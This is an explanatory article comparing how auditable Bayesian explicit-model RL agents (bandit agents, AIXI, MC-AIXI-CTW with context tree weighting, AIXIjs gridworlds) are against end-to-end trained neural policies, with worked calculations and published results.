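# Inspecting Bayesian agents with explicit world models and end-to-end trained policies

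## What are the two kinds of agent, and what does it mean to inspect one?

An agent is a program that acts on its surroundings and receives information back from them. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that improve using a numerical reward, and engineers have two broad ways to build one. An explicit-model agent has separate parts that a person can examine one by one: a set of candidate descriptions of the world, a probability for each, and a procedure that uses them to compare courses of action. An end-to-end trained policy is a neural network trained as a whole to turn observations into actions, and no part of it is assigned to hold a belief, a goal or a plan. Some AI safety researchers have long supposed that explicit-model agents are easier to check before anyone relies on them. This is plausible, though much depends on what "check" means and how large the agents are.

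Both kinds of agent work in the same loop. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. In a maze, the action might be a move north, the observation the walls in view, and the reward 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. A good policy collects as much total reward as it can, either up to a fixed number of steps ahead (the horizon) or over an unlimited future in which later rewards count for less. The agent does not know the environment's rules at the start and can infer them only from the history.

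### Two designs on one small task

The two-armed bandit, a standard exercise named after the slot machine, is small enough to show both designs in full. A player chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The player knows neither probability. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, ran both kinds of agent on this task in episodes of 20 pulls. They drew new probabilities for each episode, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. The task is difficult because testing the lever that looks worse earns less reward on average if that lever is in fact worse.

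The explicit-model agent uses environment models, which are rules that give the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the chosen action. For the bandit, one such model is that the left lever pays out 70% of the time and the right lever 40%. The model class is the set of environment models the agent can consider, which for the bandit is every possible pair of payout probabilities. The prior is the probability assigned to each model before the first pull, and here every pair is equally likely. Each pull shifts probability towards the models that predicted its result well, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior. The mixture is the average of all the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The planner uses the mixture to compare possible courses of action.

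For the bandit, all of this reduces to arithmetic on four whole numbers, the wins and losses on each lever. After $s$ wins and $f$ losses, the mixture gives a lever the probability $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ of paying next time. The planner turns each lever's counts into a Gittins index, a number that combines the expected payout with the value of what further pulls might reveal, and pulls the lever with the higher index. Suppose the left lever has paid three times in six pulls and the right lever is untouched. The mixture gives both a probability of one half, but the planner pulls the right lever because the left one is probably middling, given its six results, while the right one might pay almost every time.

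The recipe carries over to any list of models. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model class, $\rho$ one model in it, $w_0^{\rho}$ the prior probability of that model, and $\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$ the probability that it gives to the first $n$ observation-reward pairs, given the actions. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior

$$w_n^{\rho}=\frac{w_0^{\rho}\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})}{\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_0^{\nu}\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})}.$$

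*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) gives a guarantee for the mixture's predictions. If the true environment is in the class with prior probability $w$, the expected squared error of those predictions, summed over all steps, is at most $\ln(1/w)$. For a true model with a prior probability of one in a thousand, that total is at most about 6.9, however long the agent runs. An auditor can also use the guarantee in reverse, because a mixture that keeps predicting badly has no good model in its class.

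The end-to-end trained policy for the same bandit has none of these parts. Mikulik and colleagues used a network with an input layer, a memory layer called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries numbers from one step to the next, and an output layer that gives the probability of pulling each lever. Each layer was 256 units wide. The weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, start out random. The network plays a batch of episodes, and a policy-gradient algorithm calculates how to change every weight so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The calculation runs backwards through the whole episode, so it can credit an early exploratory pull for later rewards. The optimiser adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, the network plays new episodes with new levers, and the cycle repeats until performance stops improving.

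After training, the only things left to inspect are the network's weights and the contents of its memory layer. The weights, roughly 600,000 numbers by a count from the layer widths, stay fixed during play. The memory layer holds 512 numbers that change with every pull and carry whatever the network has picked up about the current pair of levers. None of these numbers is labeled as, for example, the count of wins on the left lever.

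In play, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart. Over 500 episodes and across ten separately trained networks, Mikulik and colleagues found that the networks' rewards practically matched those of the explicit agent. They also tested whether the two agents compute in the same way, by training a translator from each agent's internal state to the other's. Translating the network's memory into the explicit agent's state worked well, and the translated states produced nearly the right outputs. The opposite translation was less accurate. They attribute this to the network storing more than it needs. In a coin-prediction task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give identical counts but may leave the network in different states. Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it, because on the bandits, translation of the states alone often worked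 about as well with untrained networks. This is probably because a large random memory keeps a trace of everything that enters it.

### AIXI, the ideal explicit-model agent

Whoever wrote the model class for the bandit already knew that there were two levers with fixed payouts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that needs no such knowledge, because its class contains every environment that a computer program could produce. He named it AIXI. At step $t$ it takes the action

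$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})=o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program. The last sum is over the programs that, given the agent's actions $a$, print exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ of the history so far and then continue with one particular future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future, from the present step to $m$ steps ahead. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ operators cover all the possible futures. Each $\sum$ adds up over everything the environment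 might do at a step, and each $\max$ selects the best action available to the agent. The $\arg\max$ returns the present action that leads to the highest total.

AIXI has the same parts as the bandit agent, on a vast scale. The programs are the environment models, the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ are the prior, learning means dropping the programs that contradict the history, and the alternation is the planner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under these weights. Another agent may well do better in a given environment. The choice of prior also matters more than early accounts suggested. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that some universal priors are bad enough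 that AIXI never converges to acting optimally.

No computer can run AIXI. Evaluating the last sum requires knowing which programs print the observed history, and no general method can distinguish programs that run forever without printing anything more from programs that are merely slow. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for AIXI with an unlimited horizon, under its original definition, there isn't even a procedure whose answers improve with time until they are correct. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and finite computation cannot in general establish that they tie. The original definition of value also counts only futures in which the environment never stops responding, which no finite computation can confirm. Leike and Hutter avoided both obstacles by accepting an agent within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best and defining value one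 step at a time. A program can approach that agent's choices, but nobody can know when it has run for long enough.

Even with a computable mixture, exact planning would take too much computation. Each pull of the bandit has two possible actions and two possible results, so a complete search over 20 pulls has $4^{20}$ branches, more than a trillion. A working agent must therefore approximate both the learning and the planning. Veness and colleagues did so by sampling futures at random instead of searching them all, and by replacing the class of all programs with a class of small prediction trees, which an algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW) averages exactly and fast. Twelve years later, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, still described a good practical approximation as an open problem. Genewein and colleagues also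 judge that scalable algorithms remain elusive, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine.

Optimal behaviour is possible without an explicit world model. Most practical reinforcement learning does without one and learns policies, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, gave the first proof that such an agent can come within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run. The proof applies in the same very general setting as AIXI and assumes that the agent's class of predictors includes the true one. Their agent keeps a Bayesian mixture over predictions of its own future reward, so an auditor could read off how much reward it expects from each action but not what it expects to see. Other designs also fall between the two kinds. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve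 Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) adds predictive modules to a trained network and applies the translation test of Mikulik and colleagues to bandits whose levers change over time. Genewein and colleagues argue that a very large network trained to predict text approximates a Bayesian mixture, but leave open how far such networks come to plan implicitly after further training on rewards.

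### What inspection has to deliver

Inspecting an agent means answering four questions, called the audit questions: What does the agent believe? What does it pursue? Why did it act as it did? What would it do in a situation it has not yet met? Here, "believe" and "pursue" refer to whatever inside the agent functions as an estimate or an aim, and using these words does not imply that the agent has a mind.

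An auditor can answer all four questions about the explicit bandit agent from its written parts. Its beliefs are the win and loss counts, its aim is the discounted sum of rewards from which the Gittins index derives, and it chooses a lever because that lever's index is higher than the other's. To find out what it would do in a situation that has never arisen, the auditor puts the hypothetical counts into the same rule. With the trained network, the auditor knows which reward drove the training, but the finished network contains no written aim, and the training reward alone does not settle what the network will favour in unfamiliar circumstances. The auditor can trace every multiplication behind a pull and still be unable to explain the choice in terms of the levers. Running the network on new inputs does show what it would do in new situations, one input at a time. Mikulik and colleagues,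 for example, ran networks trained on 20 pulls for 30 and saw them continue to play sensibly in a few sample episodes.

An agent's design, the algorithm that people wrote, differs from its learned content, which is what the agent has stored after learning. An agent can have a short design and still be hard to understand. AIXI's design fits on one line, but its learned content, if anyone could compute it, would be a set of weights over infinitely many programs, many of them as hard to understand as any network. The training code of a large network is also short, and one paragraph is enough to outline the bandit network's recipe. The bandit agent is readable throughout only because its learned content happens to be four counts.

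The most widely used vocabulary for these differences comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which covers models that classify or predict and leaves out reinforcement learning. A model has simulatability if a person can work through every step from input to output in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A learning procedure has algorithmic transparency if one can prove, for instance, that training will converge to a unique solution. An explicit-model agent with a large class may have algorithmic transparency, thanks to the error bound above, but no simulatability. Lipton made a similar point about simpler models, noting that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concluded that any claim about interpretability must first define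 the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three properties and still calls interpretability ill-defined.

The belief that explicit models are easier to audit predates the current generation of neural networks. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described a common view that logic-based systems tend to be more transparent than statistical ones, and that among statistical systems, decision trees and Bayesian networks (graphs of variables linked by probabilities) are more transparent than neural networks. But it cautioned that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. It also left open how transparency changes with scale. A logic-based system of 200 rules might be clearer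 than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but the same might not hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. A user can query a Bayesian network for the probability it assigns to a particular claim, which a logic-based system does not necessarily allow.

The claim has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that people can audit explicit-model agents but cannot audit end-to-end trained policies. A single trained network from which auditors could get reliable answers to the four questions would refute this, as would an explicit-model agent whose learned content no one could interpret. The weak form is that when two agents perform a task equally well, an auditor gets correct answers sooner, or more of them, from the explicit-model agent. The agents must be equally competent because a comparison between a toy agent and a large network would mostly reflect their difference in size.

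The bandit meets that condition, and the weak form looks right there, since the explicit agent's state is four labelled counts and the network's memory is 512 unlabelled numbers. The strong form already looks doubtful, because the network's memory did translate into the explicit agent's state. However, that translation used the explicit agent as the source of correct answers. Mikulik and colleagues had picked tasks with an available exact Bayesian solution, and they point out that more complex domains typically lack one.

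## What can be read inside a context-tree-weighting agent?

MC-AIXI-CTW, Veness and colleagues' approximation to AIXI, learns by counting, as the bandit agent does, but it starts with no information about whether its world contains levers, mazes or opponents. It combines a Monte Carlo planner (MC) with a model that uses context tree weighting (CTW). An auditor can examine the model without touching the planner.

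### One tree and its forecast

Every action, observation and reward enters the model as a string of zeros and ones, and the model gives a probability for the next bit. A prediction suffix tree does this from the most recent bits. The path starts at the root and goes left if the last bit was a 1 and right if it was a 0. It branches the same way on each earlier bit until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is a 1. Veness and colleagues give an example with three leaves, for histories that end in 1, 10 and 00. The leaf for 10 holds 0.3, so after the string 1110 the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.3. Branches can differ in length, so a tree can use more of the history after some patterns than after others.

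The number at each leaf comes from counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed that leaf's pattern so far, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate of the probability of another one is

$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}.$$

The bandit agent added one to each count, whereas this rule adds one half, so it moves faster towards certainty. After four ones and no zeros it gives 0.9, where the bandit rule would give 0.83. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if one starts from a prior that favours probabilities near 0 and 1. Multiplying the successive estimates gives the probability of a whole run of bits, which depends only on how many zeros and ones it contains:

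$$P_{kt}(a,b)=\frac{\big[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(a-\tfrac12)\big]\big[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(b-\tfrac12)\big]}{(a+b)!}.$$

The model class is the set of all such trees up to a maximum depth $D$. Each tree has prior probability $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a code that describes its shape. To write the code, one walks through the tree from the root, writing 1 for each node that branches and 0 for each leaf. Leaves at depth $D$ need no symbol because they cannot branch. With $D=3$, the three-leaf tree has the code 10100 and a prior of 1/32, and the tree with only a root has the code 0 and a prior of 1/2. The priors sum to one over the class. Trees with shorter codes get higher priors, just as shorter programs do in AIXI.

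### Averaging over all the trees

There are 2 trees of depth at most one, 5 of depth at most two, 26 of depth at most three and 677 of depth at most four. Each number is one more than the square of the previous number, because a tree either stops at the root or combines any left subtree with any right subtree. At a maximum depth of 96, which Veness and colleagues used for most of their tasks, the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits.

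The fact that every node either stops or branches also makes the average over all of them cheap to compute. CTW stores one large tree, the context tree, with a count of zeros and ones at every node and not only at the leaves. At the maximum depth, a node's weighted probability $P_w$ is simply its $P_{kt}$. At every other node,

$$P_w=\tfrac12P_{kt}+\tfrac12\,P_{w0}\,P_{w1},$$

where $P_{w0}$ and $P_{w1}$ are the weighted probabilities of the two nodes below. The term with $P_{kt}$ covers the trees that stop at this node, and the product covers the trees that branch there. Since $P_{w0}$ and $P_{w1}$ are already sums over all possible subtrees on each side, one multiplication accounts for every pairing of a left subtree with a right one. The value at the root is then the exact probability of the entire history, averaged over the whole class. To forecast the next bit, one adds it to the history,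 recomputes the root and divides the new value by the old. Only the nodes on a single path from root to leaf change, so the work per bit grows in proportion to $D$. Evaluating the trees one at a time would take a number of steps on the order of $2^{2^D}$.

### Eight alternating bits

With a maximum depth of one, the calculation fits on a few lines because the class contains only two trees, each with a prior of 1/2. The root-only tree ignores the past, and the branching tree predicts each bit from the one before it. Suppose the history starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues with the eight bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

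The root has seen four zeros and four ones. The product $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdot\tfrac52\cdot\tfrac72$ is 6.5625, so

$$P_{kt}(4,4)=\frac{6.5625^2}{8!}=\frac{43.07}{40{,}320}\approx0.00107.$$

The node for "the last bit was 0" has seen four ones and no zeros, and the node for "the last bit was 1" has seen the reverse. Each of them has

$$P_{kt}=\frac{6.5625}{4!}\approx0.273.$$

The branching tree therefore gives the history a probability of $0.273\times0.273\approx0.0748$, compared with 0.00107 for the root-only tree. The weighted probability at the root is half their sum, or about 0.0379. Because the two trees have equal priors, the posterior probability that the last bit matters is $0.0748/(0.0748+0.00107)\approx0.986$.

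The history now ends in 0, so the branching tree gives probability $4.5/5=0.9$ to a 1 coming next. The root-only tree gives it $4.5/9=0.5$. Weighting these by the posterior gives a forecast of $0.986\times0.9+0.014\times0.5\approx0.89$.

A reader with a pocket calculator can check all of this, and can also work out how the belief arose and what would change it. The odds in favour of the branching tree were 2 to 1 after two bits, 6 to 1 after four, 20 to 1 after six and 70 to 1 after eight. If the ninth bit were a 0, breaking the pattern, the odds would fall to 14 to 1 and the posterior to 0.933. The model has what one might call structural readability, because a person can follow how its parts combine. It also has naming readability, in that a person knows what each part stands for, but only because "the last bit" is such a simple concept.

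### The single most probable tree

No one can look through all the trees of depth 96. An obvious shortcut is to extract the tree with the highest posterior probability and read that. Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian context trees*, developed CTW into a set of statistical tools for sequences of any symbols and showed how to find this tree exactly. For bits, the procedure is the CTW recursion with the sum replaced by a maximum:

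$$P_m=\max\left\{\tfrac12P_{kt},\ \tfrac12P_{m0}P_{m1}\right\}.$$

One computes $P_m$ from the bottom up, then walks down from the root and cuts off everything below each node where stopping gave the larger value. For the alternating bits, branching gives the larger value, so the result is the tree that uses the last bit. The exact posterior of any tree is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the CTW value at the root. An extension of the procedure finds the ten or fifty most probable trees, though the computation required grows steeply with the number requested.

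How much the top tree leaves out depends heavily on the data. Kontoyiannis and colleagues report these cases, among others:

| Sequence | Number of symbols | Maximum depth | Posterior of the top tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV-2 genome | 29,903 | 10 | 0.963 |
| Song of a wood pewee | 1,327 | 10 | 0.124 |
| Daily changes in the S&P 500 | 22,900 | 260 | 0.017 |
| Spikes of one neuron in a monkey's brain | 3,919,361 | 100 | 0.00000002 |

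Reading one tree loses very little for the genome, but for the birdsong the top five trees together hold less than 20% of the posterior. A random search that visited 274,721 different trees covered only about 61% of it.

The most probable tree can have a tiny posterior probability without being misleading, because the other trees may be nearly identical to it. In the neuron data, the 50 most probable trees all have the same basic shape, with one long branch that records the time since the last spike and one to five small extra branches. An auditor could summarise all 50 in a sentence. But together they hold only about four ten-millionths of the posterior probability, so they are weak evidence about the remaining trees.

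Kontoyiannis and colleagues also constructed a case where the most probable tree is misleading. They generated 1,850 symbols from an alphabet of six, with each symbol depending only on the one three places back. The most probable tree was the bare root, with a posterior of 0.35, and someone who read only that tree would conclude that the model had found no memory in the sequence. But trees of depth three held about 65% of the posterior, divided among many variants that were each less probable than the root. Searching near the top tree would not have corrected the mistake. A sampler that moved in small steps from the bare root made a million moves without reaching any of the other leading trees, because the trees in between were extremely improbable.

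More data makes the true tree easier to identify. Kontoyiannis and colleagues cite a theorem that, for binary sequences generated by a tree in the class, the most probable tree eventually becomes the smallest correct one and remains so. In a simulation with three symbols, the true tree ranked fourth after 1,000 observations, with a posterior probability of 0.02, and first after 10,000, with a probability of 0.39.

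MC-AIXI-CTW is also harder to audit because it predicts from an average over trees, including improbable ones, rather than from its most probable tree. Designers can avoid this by building an agent that predicts from its top tree alone, as the earlier algorithm BLHT did. But Veness and colleagues note that averaging has a much stronger guarantee of converging to correct predictions. It also seems to predict better in practice. Kontoyiannis and colleagues compared CTW's average with four methods that commit to one model before predicting, using simulated data, a coronavirus gene and the birdsong. The average beat the best of them by between 1.2% and 4.8% on a standard measure of prediction error, partly because only the average kept learning during the test.

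An auditor can sample many trees from the posterior instead of relying on a single one. *Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees* (Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis, 2022) shows that the posterior over trees has the form of a branching process. The auditor starts at the root, chooses at random whether to branch, and repeats the choice at each new node. For bits, the probability of branching is the share of $P_w$ that comes from the product term, which is 70/71 at the root of the alternating example. Each run produces one tree, which is an independent sample from the exact posterior. In the misleading case above, about 650 of every thousand sampled trees would have depth three, so the auditor would be likely to notice the memory. The exact probability that the model distinguishes between histories beyond a given pattern is the product of the branching probabilities along the path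 to that pattern.

### From a string of bits to an agent's world

CTW was a data compression method that had to be adapted to model an environment. The agent chooses its own actions, so it does not need to predict them. The bits of an action therefore join the history that later forecasts can use, but they do not change any counts. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) described this version, with one context tree for all the bits of the percept (the observation and reward).

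A single tree can mix up the counts for different kinds of bit. For example, the same recent pattern might precede a bit that reports a wall at one time and a digit of the reward at another. In the longer paper that followed, Veness and colleagues used a separate tree for each bit of the percept. Each tree also uses the earlier bits of the same percept, so it is one level deeper than the tree before it. The probability of a complete percept is the product of the probabilities that the trees assign to its bits. This factored version performed at least as well as the single tree on their tasks. It is also easier to audit, because each tree predicts a bit with a known meaning, such as whether there is a wall to the north.

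Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. The last two columns below follow from their settings. The number of trees equals the number of percept bits, and the memory is the depth divided by the number of bits per cycle. A cycle is one action and the percept that follows it.

| Task | Bits per action / observation / reward | Depth $D$ | Trees | Memory in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
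| Corridor of four cells | 1 / 1 / 1 | 32 | 2 | 10.7 |
| Cheese maze | 2 / 4 / 5 | 96 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Tiger | 2 / 2 / 7 | 96 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Extended tiger | 2 / 3 / 8 | 96 | 11 | 7.4 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 2 / 1 / 1 | 96 | 2 | 24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 / 18 / 3 | 64 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 2 / 2 / 2 | 32 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 42 | 7 | 5.3 |
| Partially observable Pacman | 2 / 16 / 8 | 96 | 24 | 3.7 |

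With enough experience and planning time, the agent came close to optimal play on all but the last, where nobody knows what optimal play is.

The tiger task shows what kind of belief the trees can represent. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other earns 10. The agent can also give up one point to listen, and what it hears correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. A person who had heard the tiger on the left twice would put the chance that it is there at 97%. MC-AIXI-CTW stores counts of what followed patterns such as "listened, heard left, listened, heard left, opened left", with no variable for the tiger's position.

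An auditor can still recover the belief by decoding the rewards. The agent receives them as unsigned binary numbers, shifted so that none is negative. If the shift is 100, the smallest that works, then meeting the tiger becomes 0, listening becomes 99 and finding the gold becomes 110. In seven binary digits these are 0000000, 1100011 and 1101110. The leading digit is 0 only when the agent meets the tiger, so the tree for that digit, queried with the pattern above, gives the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. For a well-trained agent, this should be near 0.97. The auditor can read the probability exactly, but must know the task, the encoding and which tree to query.

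### Pacman

The largest task is a version of the arcade game Pacman, in which the agent collects food in a 17 × 17 maze while four ghosts roam and sometimes chase it. The agent sees only part of the maze, through 16 observation bits that encode walls on four sides, ghosts in view in four directions, food within each of three smelling distances, food in view in four directions, and whether a power pill is active. The underlying game has about $10^{60}$ possible states.

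The model has 24 context trees with depths from 96 to 119. The extra levels hold bits from the current percept, so every tree has the same 96 bits of earlier history. At 26 bits per cycle, this history covers the action just chosen, three complete cycles and part of a fourth. If a ghost moved out of sight five moves ago, the only trace of it is a small change in some counts.

Veness and colleagues give an upper bound on the order of $tD\log(|\mathcal{O}||\mathcal{R}|)$ for the number of nodes after $t$ cycles, where $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and rewards. In Pacman, $D$ is 96 and the logarithm is 24, the number of percept bits, so the trees can gain roughly $96\times24=2{,}304$ nodes per cycle. That would be 230 million nodes in 100,000 cycles, which would take a person more than seven years to inspect at one node per second. The true number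 is lower because familiar patterns add no new nodes.

The tree is hard to interpret even apart from its size. Each input bit has a clear meaning, unlike a typical unit in a trained network, and a node near the root may translate into something like "moved north, no reward". But a node 60 levels down stands for a particular setting of 60 consecutive bits, and no node stands for a concept such as a ghost or being chased.

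The trees must also branch on bits in order, starting with the most recent. In the six-symbol example, the rule "look three places back" is simple to state, but its tree needs all 216 leaves because it must first branch on two irrelevant symbols. In Pacman, if the observation comes before the reward in each percept, a tree that predicts the next observation from the last one must first branch on the two bits of the current action and the eight bits of the last reward. One regularity about ghosts can therefore reappear under many combinations of action and reward, each with its own counts, and an auditor would have to recognise that these are copies of the same rule.

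A tree can be easy to read when it has few symbols and short branches. In the stock-market data, Kontoyiannis and colleagues coded each day's change as one of seven sizes, and the top tree had a depth of five. From it they concluded that after a large move, the previous day's change is enough to predict the next, while after small moves it helps to look further back, though never more than a trading week. The tree was readable because the seven symbols were meaningful and the data supported a shallow tree, and neither condition holds in Pacman.

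Veness and colleagues had access to every count in every tree of their agent, but they described what it had learned in Pacman by watching it play, as anyone would with a neural network. They concluded that it had learned not to run into walls, how to find food from limited information and how to escape from ghosts. They also saw it behave erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. They judged that the main thing it had not yet learned was to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

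Reading the model would still have been useful for interpreting the remark about power pills. The listed rewards include points for food and for clearing the maze but none for catching a ghost, so the agent may have had little reason to chase ghosts. One cannot tell from its behavior alone whether it failed to learn that ghosts become harmless, or learned this but had nothing to gain from it. One could use the trees to distinguish these explanations by computing the predicted penalty for walking into a ghost with the power-pill bit on and again with it off.

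Veness and colleagues acknowledged that the agent will do poorly wherever no tree of bounded depth predicts well, and that it needs a prohibitive amount of experience where only a large tree will do. Their error bound shows why, since it includes a term for each leaf of the true tree, and that term grows with the logarithm of the number of visits to the leaf. They thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real-world images or sound. One of the remedies they proposed was to let branches test chosen yes-or-no properties of the history instead of raw bits.

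These limits affect what a posterior means. The 0.986 in the alternating example is the probability that the last bit matters, assuming that one of the two trees is correct. In Pacman, no tree in the class is correct, because whether a corridor still contains food can depend on a visit made hundreds of moves earlier, and the agent's memory covers fewer than four cycles. The posterior then ranks approximations by how well they have predicted so far, and a high value is not evidence that the favoured tree describes the game.

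### What does the agent believe?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the Pacman agent believes that walking towards a ghost is dangerous. The auditor writes out a recent history in which the bit for "ghost visible to the north" is on, adds the action "north", and computes the probability of the rewards that include the penalty for being caught. The probability of one fully specified percept is a product of 24 forecasts. The probability of a given reward is the sum of 65,536 such products, one for each observation that might accompany it, which a computer can easily calculate. The planner's samples would give the same result on average, so the auditor is examining the same belief that the planner uses.

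The result applies to one history. Even with the ghost bit and the action fixed, the other 93 bits of context can take about $10^{28}$ combinations, and the forecast may differ between them. To claim that the agent believes ghosts are dangerous in general, the auditor must decide which histories are typical, sample from them and report an average. Auditors who define "typical" differently could reach different conclusions about the same trees.

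The counts show how much evidence supports each forecast. A pattern that has never occurred has counts of zero and zero, and its own forecast is one half, which the model then blends with forecasts from shorter patterns. A pattern followed by 500 zeros and 500 ones also has a forecast of one half. The auditor can see from the counts that the first forecast is based on no data, while the second is based on 1,000 observations split evenly between the two outcomes.

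An auditor can find out exactly what the agent believes about any situation they can spell out in bits, but can't read a general answer about ghosts from the context trees. For the same situations, an end-to-end trained policy gives the probability of each action, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW gives a forecast of what will happen and the number of times something similar has happened before.

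## What do gridworld agents with hand-written hypotheses show?

The Pacman agent's trees have no node for a ghost because nobody defined one. A designer can avoid this by writing each hypothesis in terms an auditor will use, for example "the reward is in the top right corner". AIXIjs, a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser, uses hypotheses of this kind for small mazes. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016) describes the software and a first round of experiments, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports a later round. Aslanides decided against context tree weighting because it would learn too slowly for a short demonstration.

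### The maze and the hypotheses

The gridworld is a square grid of tiles, each of which is empty floor, a wall or a reward dispenser. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put, then observes which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for a step on empty floor and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser gives 100 points with a fixed probability, usually 0.75. Dispensers look exactly like empty floor, so the agent can find one only by standing on tiles and waiting for a reward.

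A model class containing every possible maze would be far too large. Even with only two kinds of tile, a 6 × 6 grid has $2^{36}$ layouts, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues therefore wrote two narrower classes.

In the location class, the agent knows where the walls are, that there is exactly one dispenser, and how often it dispenses reward. The agent is uncertain only about the dispenser's location, so the class has one hypothesis for each open tile. A 10 × 10 maze therefore has at most 100 hypotheses. Having five dispensers instead of one would raise that limit to about 75 million.

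The Dirichlet class, named after a probability distribution over categories, has a separate small model for every tile. A single observation shows whether a tile is a wall. For other tiles, the model counts payouts and failures and applies the same rule as the bandit agent, so after $n$ visits without a reward it assigns probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$ to the tile being empty. This class handles unknown walls and any number of dispensers, but it treats every tile as unrelated to the others.

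AIXIjs draws the agent's beliefs on top of the maze. With the location class, darker green tiles are more likely to contain the dispenser. With the Dirichlet class, unknown tiles are white, known walls are pale blue, and deeper purple tiles are less likely to contain a dispenser.

### One visit to an empty cell

A grid of nine open cells shows how the colours change. Each cell starts with a probability of 1/9 of containing the dispenser. The agent stands on one cell for a step and receives no reward. If the dispenser were there, this would happen a quarter of the time, and if it were anywhere else, it would happen every time. The mixture therefore gave the result a probability of

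$$\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac89\cdot1=\tfrac{11}{12}.$$

Bayes' rule divides each hypothesis's term in this sum by the total. The visited cell's probability falls to $\tfrac{1}{36}\big/\tfrac{11}{12}=\tfrac{1}{33}$, and that of each of the other eight rises to $\tfrac19\big/\tfrac{11}{12}=\tfrac{4}{33}$. A second failure on the visited cell would lower its probability to 1/129. A single reward there would raise it to 1, because the cell never gives a reward under any other hypothesis.

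The display shows at a glance what the agent believes, which is the first audit question. The Pacman agent's trees could not be read this quickly. Here the labels are correct by construction because a person chose the hypotheses and attached a meaning to each, but labels for models that an agent learns for itself may not be correct.

### What the agents did

The standard test was a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times, typically for 200 steps. Besides the usual reward-seeking agent, he tested three exploring agents that ignore the maze's rewards and seek an internal reward instead. The Kullback-Leibler agent gets this reward for reducing the uncertainty in its posterior. The Shannon and Square agents get it for observations to which the mixture gave a low probability, and differ only in the formula for the reward. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles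 that each agent had visited by step 200, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Agent | Location class | Dirichlet class |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The agents' beliefs explain most of this pattern. In the location class, an agent has nothing left to learn after the first reward, so the Kullback-Leibler agent wanders at random. The other two stay on the dispenser because its payouts are the only thing they still can't predict. In the Dirichlet class, an agent that finds a dispenser learns nothing about the other tiles, so it still has a reason to visit them.

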